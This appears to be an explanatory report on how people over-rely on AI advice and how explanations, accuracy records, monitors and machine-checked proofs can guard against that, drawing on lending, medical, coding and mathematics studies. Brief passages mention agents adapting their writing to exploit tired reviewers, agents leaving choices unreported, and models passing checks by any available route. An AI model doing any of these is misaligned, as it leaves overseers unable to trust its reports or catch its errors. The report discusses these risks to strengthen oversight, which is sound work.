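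The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice (p = 0.04), and it took hardly any extra time. But neither of those rates changed clearly on its own, and with this many comparisons, one result at that level is weak evidence. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

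None of the three changes significantly affected accuracy on the law questions, where resisting bad advice doesn't guarantee a right answer. On the jar estimates, none improved the balance between resisting bad advice and using good advice. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards a bad estimate fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards a good one also fell, from 91% to 67%. People who saw the advice without the final calculation spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to their first attempt, as those who saw the full calculation.

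Highlighting may have failed partly because a word can be unlikely without being wrong. A model that could write "large", "big" or "sizeable" gives each a low probability even if its confidence in the fact is high. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. On the law questions, their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they had chosen correctly.

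All the groups answered before they saw any advice, so the experiment can't show how these changes would work for an officer who sees the recommendation first.

Some evidence from real lending suggests that encouraging people to question advice can help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. This experiment is closer to a bank's situation than those using law questions or jars of beans, but an instruction to staff may become less effective with repetition.

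### Evidence beside the advice

An interface can show people the source material instead of warning them to check. The officer might see the payslip next to the model's claim about income. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people judged eight factual claims with help from an AI that was right about half of them. They saw its verdict and how certain it was, and could click to open two documents it had used. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no reasons. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

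| What people saw | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Evidence and reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Evidence and reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

Reliance did not differ by a statistically significant amount between groups, so written reasons had no detectable effect on it when people could open the documents. But people given reasons were less likely to open all the documents (55% and 57% in the two groups with reasons, compared with 83% in the group without), so some evidently used the reasons as a substitute for the evidence.

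These results show that people will read evidence if it takes one click and stays on the same screen. Only three of the 208 people opened none of it. In earlier studies with links to outside sources, people opened the links between 10% and 28% of the time. Because every group could open the documents, the results don't show whether evidence reduces overreliance.

Caution also led people to decline to use about 27% of the correct verdicts. They could choose more research for free in the experiment, but a bank would have to pay someone to do it. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A bad source with plenty of numbers can mislead readers who judge evidence this way.

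### A traffic light for doctors

A warning is less likely to put people off good advice if it appears mainly when the advice is bad. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to target warnings this way in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

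Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues, which the researchers call a nudge. One was ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated its confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

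Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is among the better evidence for any change in presentation, because it comes from a randomised trial with professionals, and reviewers marked the answers without knowing who had seen the cues. The gain is about half the loss that planted errors caused in the earlier trial in Pakistan, although that trial used different doctors and a different version of ChatGPT.

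The average combines sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show whether doctors rejected more errors or accepted more good advice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The same doctors saw both the traffic light and the accuracy figure, so the trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues.

The traffic light also gives doctors a second opinion from other models, so it changes more than how the advice is presented. That opinion may be unusually good in this experiment because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and the models were checking for errors that ChatGPT hadn't made. When a model makes its own mistake, similar models may share it and give the answer an orange or green light. A trial with naturally occurring errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

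### Explanations that people choose not to see

Many products hide the explanation behind a button, which saves space and spares people who don't want it. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School tested whether people would press the button when the explanation might be uncomfortable. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans, and could see an AI's predictions of who was likely to default. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could.

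Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports a study in which some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents and others received $1 only if the loan was repaid. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the prediction more often, but they also avoided the explanation more often. When the instructions drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants with a fixed bonus. This difference almost disappeared when the explanation contained arbitrary details instead of race and gender.

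In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who learned that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned them more money. Someone who wants the bonus can avoid having to choose between money and fairness by not looking at the explanation.

Following a discriminatory recommendation isn't necessarily overreliance as defined here, because the prediction about repayment may be right. But an officer who skips the explanation to avoid learning about discrimination will also miss anything else she could have learned from it, such as that the model counted a debt the applicant has repaid.

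People can also skip explanations because they don't realise how useful they are. In a second experiment, Chan showed participants a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

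After this news, the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, even though the explanation should have become more valuable. If the gap was the reason for the label, they now knew that the AI had misjudged it. The amount rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%. So people who know something the model doesn't may fail to ask for the explanation that would let them use that knowledge.

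A bank could show explanations automatically, but the experiments with feature scores and written reasons suggest that some staff would accept more wrong advice. It could also assign someone whose pay doesn't depend on loan repayment to read the explanations, which would remove the motive Chan found for avoiding them.

### Reviewing an agent's work

All of these trials concerned one piece of advice at a time. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to gather an applicant's records, reconcile them and draft a decision. A person who checked every step would save no time by using the agent. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, distinguish three ways of overseeing such work: auditing it afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it.

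Mitchell and colleagues' position paper collects proposals for keeping the overseer alert and skilled. It tests none of them, and most come from research on other kinds of automation. The table groups the main proposals and gives the most relevant evidence from the studies described so far.

| Proposal | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make approval take thought | Record a decision before seeing the agent's; choose whether to see its output; answer questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" | Trials of the first two on single decisions, with mixed results for deciding first |
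| Ask for fewer, better approvals | Limit what the agent may do alone; review related changes together; automate routine checks | No direct trial |
| Measure the reviewer | Track review time, disagreement and requests for evidence; plant known errors | No direct trial |
| Train people | Practise the task without AI; learn which errors to expect and how to notice fatigue | Trained doctors still scored lower when advice contained errors |
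| Limit fatigue | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts | No direct trial |
| Assign and reward reviewers well | Choose experts; separate reviewers from people who gain by approval; reward careful checking | Indirect support from Chan's experiment on bonuses |

Mitchell and colleagues describe two of their monitoring proposals as new. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires, which could mean the agent is adapting to weak oversight. They concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measures without checking more carefully.

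#### What reviewers of code miss

A laboratory study gives some idea of which proposals are promising, although it tested none of them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

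Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, they checked the code in at least one way beyond the compulsory check, but those checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five of the 35 tasks, they had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

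A system that only counted requests for evidence would therefore have rated most of these reviewers as careful. Review time may also mislead. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but the longer time includes the repair, so some of the difference may come from finding the defect rather than from reading more closely.

The study offers more support for choosing expert reviewers. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

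Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to find out whether a reviewer is still paying attention. Showing reviewers the errors they missed may also help them catch later ones. In one study, participants saw which of their solutions had failed after the first three tasks. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before but were better at recognising a defect when a check exposed it. The feedback may have taught them this, or they may just have had more practice.

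Any extra alertness may not last. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task where the automatic checks had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group had only six people. If the effect is real, occasional planted errors would be more useful for measuring reviewers' attention than for maintaining it.

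Reviewers also need to know which of an agent's many choices to examine. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing the agent's summary of its work with the full log of its actions to find anything the summary left out or misreported. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent made without telling the user, such as an assumption about an unclear instruction, and point to the evidence the user needs to check them. A monitor that did this well could reduce the decisions the loan officer has to examine from, say, three hundred to three, but she would then rely on it to catch every important one.

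## Is a proven record of accuracy enough without an explanation?

Explanations often fail to help people catch a model's mistakes, and warnings help only sometimes. The loan officer could ask instead for evidence of how often the model has been right. If its record is good enough, she may not need to know how it works.

Most of this debate concerns medicine, where a patient can die from either an unexplained mistake or the use of a less accurate model. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus, nor any shift towards either side over the six years the papers covered.

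### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as a representative of one side of the debate, argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that when nobody fully understands the causes of a disease, a careful test of whether a treatment works is better evidence than a theory of why it should work.

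The same reasoning applies to models. A less accurate model misses more disease or sends more healthy people for needless tests. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's conclusion that, without evidence of some offsetting benefit to patients, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument, because under it models must meet the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

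Good explanations have also misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by cutting out the breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that patients survived just as long after smaller operations.

Critics reply that models differ from drugs in important ways. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way every year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A model may also perform poorly when it is used in a new place. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that, during training, did better than expert ophthalmologists, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade.

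The Thai case is a good argument against trusting a record from somewhere else, but a weaker argument for explainability. Staff could see that the model was failing to grade images, and they needed better lighting. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that a doctor can judge whether a model suits her patient by comparing the patient with the people in its training data. She can do that without an explanation of any single output, provided the developer publishes a description of those people.

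### Believing an output and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a doctor in believing an output that she can't trace. Their answer, which they call computational reliabilism, is that she is justified if the output comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose an AI calculates chemotherapy doses. She can believe that a dose is right because the system is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can establish that it is:

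- Verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects something real or is a side effect of how someone built the model.
- The system's history of successful and unsuccessful use.
- The judgment of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that post hoc explanations don't remove the need for evidence of reliability. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain the first, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heatmap is faithful. The second program may be as hard to follow as the first, so she again has to ask whether it is reliable. This objection is strong against post hoc explanations but weaker against an interpretable model, which needs no second program.

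Their position on transparency isn't entirely clear. They say that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues ask how the two statements fit together.

Doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's prediction and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as the risk rose. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby might never become ill. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

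Véliz and colleagues worry that a black box's recommendations may already have value judgments built in. If it recommends chemotherapy, the patient can't tell whether the recommendation assumes that she values a longer life over less pain. Durán and Jongsma answer that the system should rank suitable treatments and list their risks, so that she can choose. This helps more if the system ranks treatments by a stated goal, such as survival, than if nobody knows what the ranking reflects.

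### Explanations that reassure falsely

Some researchers go further and argue that a hospital may be safer without the explanations now available. Citing the 2021 paper *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, Hatherley and colleagues note that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model's calculation. It therefore adds a second possible source of error. A paper by Babic and colleagues, described in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, raises the same problem. A simple function supplies the explanation while the black box still makes the decisions.

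Tests of heatmaps support this worry. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports a study of seven widely used heatmap methods on X-rays showing any of ten conditions. The heatmaps were consistently worse than human experts at locating signs of disease, and the researchers concluded that the methods weren't reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

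Even an accurate heatmap may not be very informative. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a breast scan that a model has classified as high risk. The highlighted areas may look relevant, but they give a doctor who disagrees with the model little reason to change her mind. A record of how often the model has been right would help her more, which is why people who distrust current explanations would rather put the effort into validation.

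### The asthma problem

Validation can miss a dangerous error if it tests the wrong thing. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe a mid-1990s American project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by taking pairs of patients, one who had died and one who had survived, and counting how often a model gave the higher risk to the one who died. On one dataset, a neural network did so for 86% of pairs and logistic regression for 77%. On another, the neural network led by about two percentage points.

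The project also tried a method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that treatment, they would have been at much higher risk.

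Suppose a hospital gives its asthma patients intensive care and 5% of them die, but 20% would die if they were sent home. Among other patients, 10% die. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk will match the hospital's records. It will also pass a test on held-out patients, since they received the same care. But if the hospital sends asthma patients home because their predicted risk is lower than other patients', four times as many of them will die.

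The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had made the same error about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

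Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for each of ten pairs of features. It scored 85.7% on the second dataset, compared with 84.6% for a random forest and 84.3% for logistic regression. It again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Here an accurate model was also readable, though whether simple models usually match complex ones is a separate question.

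Blackman and Veerapen quote London, who draws a different lesson. The model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and was wrong only if people took its output as the risk a patient would face without treatment. With fuller data on treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

Both readings are fair, but London's makes the record of accuracy look less useful on its own. The hospital planned to use the predictions to change patients' care, and no test on past patients could show the effects of that change. A person reading the rules noticed the problem in advance, but only because the rule contradicted what doctors already knew. An equally harmful rule that sounded sensible might have been missed.

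A randomised trial might have exposed the problem too, but it would have led to some patients' deaths. It could also have missed the problem. If 5% of patients had asthma and the model raised their death rate from 5% to 20%, it would cause 0.75 extra deaths per 100 patients. If it also cut the death rate among everyone else from 10% to 9%, it would prevent 0.95 deaths per 100 patients, and the trial would show fewer deaths overall.

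### Accuracy and patients' health

Rudin holds that people should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only if no interpretable model can match its accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues go further, arguing that a less accurate model that doctors understand may sometimes be better for patients than a more accurate one that they don't, because a model affects patients only through what doctors do with it.

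Those who think a record of accuracy is not enough mainly cite algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque. Suppose a black box is right 92% of the time, and doctors accept 80% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. The doctors would then be right 76% of the time. With a clearer model that is right only 88% of the time, they would be right about 83% of the time if they accepted 90% of its right answers and still corrected 30% of its wrong ones.

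Some doctors also want something other than accuracy. In a study of pathologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some wanted the AI to be as accurate as possible, while others just wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to judge. Patients may have other priorities. Participants in a citizens' jury study were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

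The argument depends on doctors using clearer models better, and the experiments described earlier give only weak grounds to expect that. Bell and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how well people understood interpretable and black-box models, and Skirzynski and colleagues found that people could rely too much on interpretable models as well. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that a clearer model may do better, and they report no case in which one improved patients' health. In 2023 they could fairly add that there was little evidence that even the most accurate black boxes benefited patients, but there is now some from breast screening.

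### A trial of breast screening

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In the MASAI trial, according to Lund University, an AI marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. The trial did not require anyone to explain how the AI arrived at its scores.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Counting these cancers is a harder test than measuring accuracy on old scans, because it includes cancers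 that nobody saw at the time of screening.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger or more advanced interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

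The researchers set out to show that AI didn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

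The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

AI helped find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The others might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate may overstate the benefit. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Data on deaths would be better evidence, but the main outcome was interval cancer.

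#### What the trial leaves open

MASAI is good evidence that a health service can establish the safety of an opaque system by testing it. But no group of radiologists in the trial received fuller explanations, so it doesn't show whether those would have improved the results further. The marks on the scans were also a partial explanation, since they showed radiologists where to look.

At least one radiologist read every scan, and the researchers told ecancer that their findings don't support replacing radiologists. The trial took place in one country with experienced radiologists, one type of mammography machine and one AI system. A hospital with different machines or patients would be relying on a record of accuracy from somewhere else, as the clinic in Thailand did.

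A good record can also go out of date when conditions change in the place where the algorithm earned it. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned, correctly, that cancers are more severe in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory shuts down five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate the severity of cancers there, and some patients may have surgery they don't need. This would be hard to notice, because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks like a success.

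Even a trial this large provides little evidence about small groups. The benefit in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but there were only about 175 interval cancers. In a group that made up 1% of participants, the researchers would expect about one interval cancer among the roughly 530 women screened without AI. If AI doubled that group's risk, they would expect about two among the women screened with it, and they couldn't distinguish that increase from chance.

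A model's average accuracy also cannot show that a particular person was treated fairly. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, procedural fairness requires an explanation. A patient who loses a hospital bed to someone else needs to know why in order to challenge the decision. Blackman and Veerapen reply that if a person makes the final decision with help from a black box, the patient can still question that person's reasons. But a person who simply accepted the model's ranking has no reasons of her own to give.

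### When is less explanation acceptable?

These arguments suggest five conditions under which a good record can make up for a missing explanation. A hospital or a bank can check each one.

1. **People learn soon whether the model was right.** They need to find out in time to stop using it, and they need to see both kinds of mistake. A bank sees which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
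2. **The model's use is close to the conditions of its test.** This covers the people, the equipment, the version of the model and the decision it informs. The pneumonia models failed here because the tests used patients whose care the predictions had not affected.
3. **A single mistake does limited harm, or someone can reverse it.**
4. **Someone keeps monitoring the results, with enough cases to notice a decline.**
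5. **Nobody affected is owed reasons.** A person who loses something to which she has a claim usually is, whether or not the law says so.

The fourth condition is harder to meet than it sounds. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year with AI would expect about 78 interval cancers at the MASAI rate. Chance alone could easily move that number by 18 in either direction, so the programme would struggle to detect an increase of less than about a quarter from one year's screening. A clinic that screens 5,000 women would expect about eight, and might not notice an increase until it reached about 70%. Both would also have to wait two years for a full count of the cancers.

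Other signs appear sooner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim safety check on the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and 2.2% of women were called back for more tests with AI and 2.0% without. At the 2.2% rate, a programme screening 50,000 women a year would call back about 21 a week, so a sudden change after a new machine arrived could show up within weeks.

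The table applies the conditions to screening as MASAI tested it and to the neural network for pneumonia.

| Condition | AI in breast screening | Neural network for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Results known soon | Largely: callbacks within weeks, missed cancers within two years | Partly: deaths are known, but not how a patient would have done with different care |
| Use close to the test | Yes, with similar women, machines and radiologists | No: the predictions would change who receives hospital care |
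| Mistakes limited or reversible | Partly: a radiologist reads every scan, but may miss a cancer | No: a patient sent home may die |
| Monitoring | Feasible in a large programme | Feasible, but patients would die before it showed a problem |
| Nobody owed reasons | Largely: every woman still has her scan read | No: a patient refused a bed can reasonably ask why |

Breast screening meets the conditions, though it is weakest on the third. When one radiologist reads a woman's scan instead of two, she loses a second chance for someone to spot her cancer. That risk is acceptable mainly because the researchers measured it in the trial and found that screening with AI missed no more cancers than they had allowed for. A programme with different machines would have to run its own test to show that the risk is acceptable there too.

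The pneumonia network fails, but a hospital could use it more safely by admitting everyone whom doctors would normally admit and using the network only to find other patients who might need a bed. A falsely low score for someone with asthma would then not change her care. But the hospital would lose the savings from sending more people home, which were the reason for the project.

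## Which checks can replace an explanation of a single output?

A loan officer can learn from a model's track record how often it is right, but not whether it is right about a particular applicant. For some tasks, people can test the answer itself. Nobody needs a sudoku program to explain its solution, because anyone can check that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Most checks are less complete and leave people something to judge for themselves.

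### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the strictest check. Lean is a computer language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical statements and proofs that a program can verify. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally verify every result.

Take the claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number. A proof has four steps:

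1. Call the numbers *a* and *b*. Both are even, so *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 2*m* for some whole numbers *k* and *m*.
2. By substitution, *a* + *b* = 2*k* + 2*m*.
3. By the distributive law, 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*).
4. So *a* + *b* is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

Lean expands a proof like this until every step rests on a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem. A small program, the kernel, then checks that each step has exactly the form its rule allows. If step 3 ended in 2(*k* − *m*), the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. The rest of the software helps people build proofs, and according to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, mistakes in it don't affect the result because the kernel checks the finished proof.

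The check works the same way however the author found the proof, and it examines the last line as strictly as the first. This matters because AI models can write enormous proofs. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean code runs to 17.4 million lines. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need about 200 days to finish it.

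#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning the language. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

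A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, just as it would expose the wrong sign in step 3 above. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable. All three withdrawals trace to one mistake, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so the mistake could easily have been in that group by chance. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of which needed repairs to their proofs. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors.

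#### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Lean checks a proof against the statement someone typed, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the right one. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

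Someone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the Lean version covered only odd values of *a*, *b* and *c*, it would be trivially true, because powers of odd numbers are odd and the sum of two odd numbers is even. Lean would accept a very short proof, and anyone who read only that "Fermat's Last Theorem" had passed the check would wrongly believe that the full theorem had been proved.

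A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with the intended one quickly, but some statements rest on very long definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A random mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This reasoning covers mistakes like the zero in Fermat's theorem, but not mistakes that leave a statement provable, like the restriction to odd numbers.

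The Lean code may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked" would be wrong about roughly one in eight of these theorems.

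#### Loopholes and bugs

Even a correct statement can have a worthless proof, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. Lean's manual shows how someone who adds a false axiom can prove that two equals five. A reader therefore has to check which axioms a proof uses. According to the manual, this check assumes that whoever wrote any imported code is not "very cunningly malicious". That assumption needs more care when a model wrote the code, because training may have rewarded the model for passing checks by any available route.

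The kernel can have bugs as well. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it only because of a mistake in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers say they had a fix an hour later (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reposted on the links site skybrian-links). People can export a finished proof and check it separately from the main Lean program, as Lean's list of questions explains. This second check is less likely to have the same bug if it uses a kernel that someone else wrote.

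Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

#### A proof that people also understand

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture which implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof obtained with an internal Claude model. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he gives two reasons for believing it. It has a Lean certificate, and other experts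 have gone through it and understood it, including four who have already written their own exposition.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of OpenAI's October results, had a Lean certificate. But Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had understood the proof a day after its release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

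If Lean has checked two proofs and both formal statements are right, the theorems are equally certain, even if experts understand only one of the proofs. Understanding a proof gives experts a second way to confirm that it proves the intended theorem, which Lean can't check, and lets them use its methods on other problems. But a mathematician who only needs to know whether a conjecture is true can manage without that understanding.

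### Tests and reversals in software

A programmer could use Lean to prove that a program meets its specification, but would first have to state formally everything the program should do. Most programmers rely on tests instead. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects.

Passing a test shows that the program works on that input. Suppose a defect affects one input in 10,000. Five hundred randomly chosen tests have only about a 5% chance of revealing it, and a programmer would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Programmers do much better by choosing awkward inputs, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, but they have to think of them first. If one model writes both the program and its tests, it may misread a requirement the same way in both, and every test will pass.

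Programmers can also reverse a bad change after it has gone into use, and the share of changes they reverse gives some idea of how many were bad. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of changes were labelled as AI-written.

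| | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

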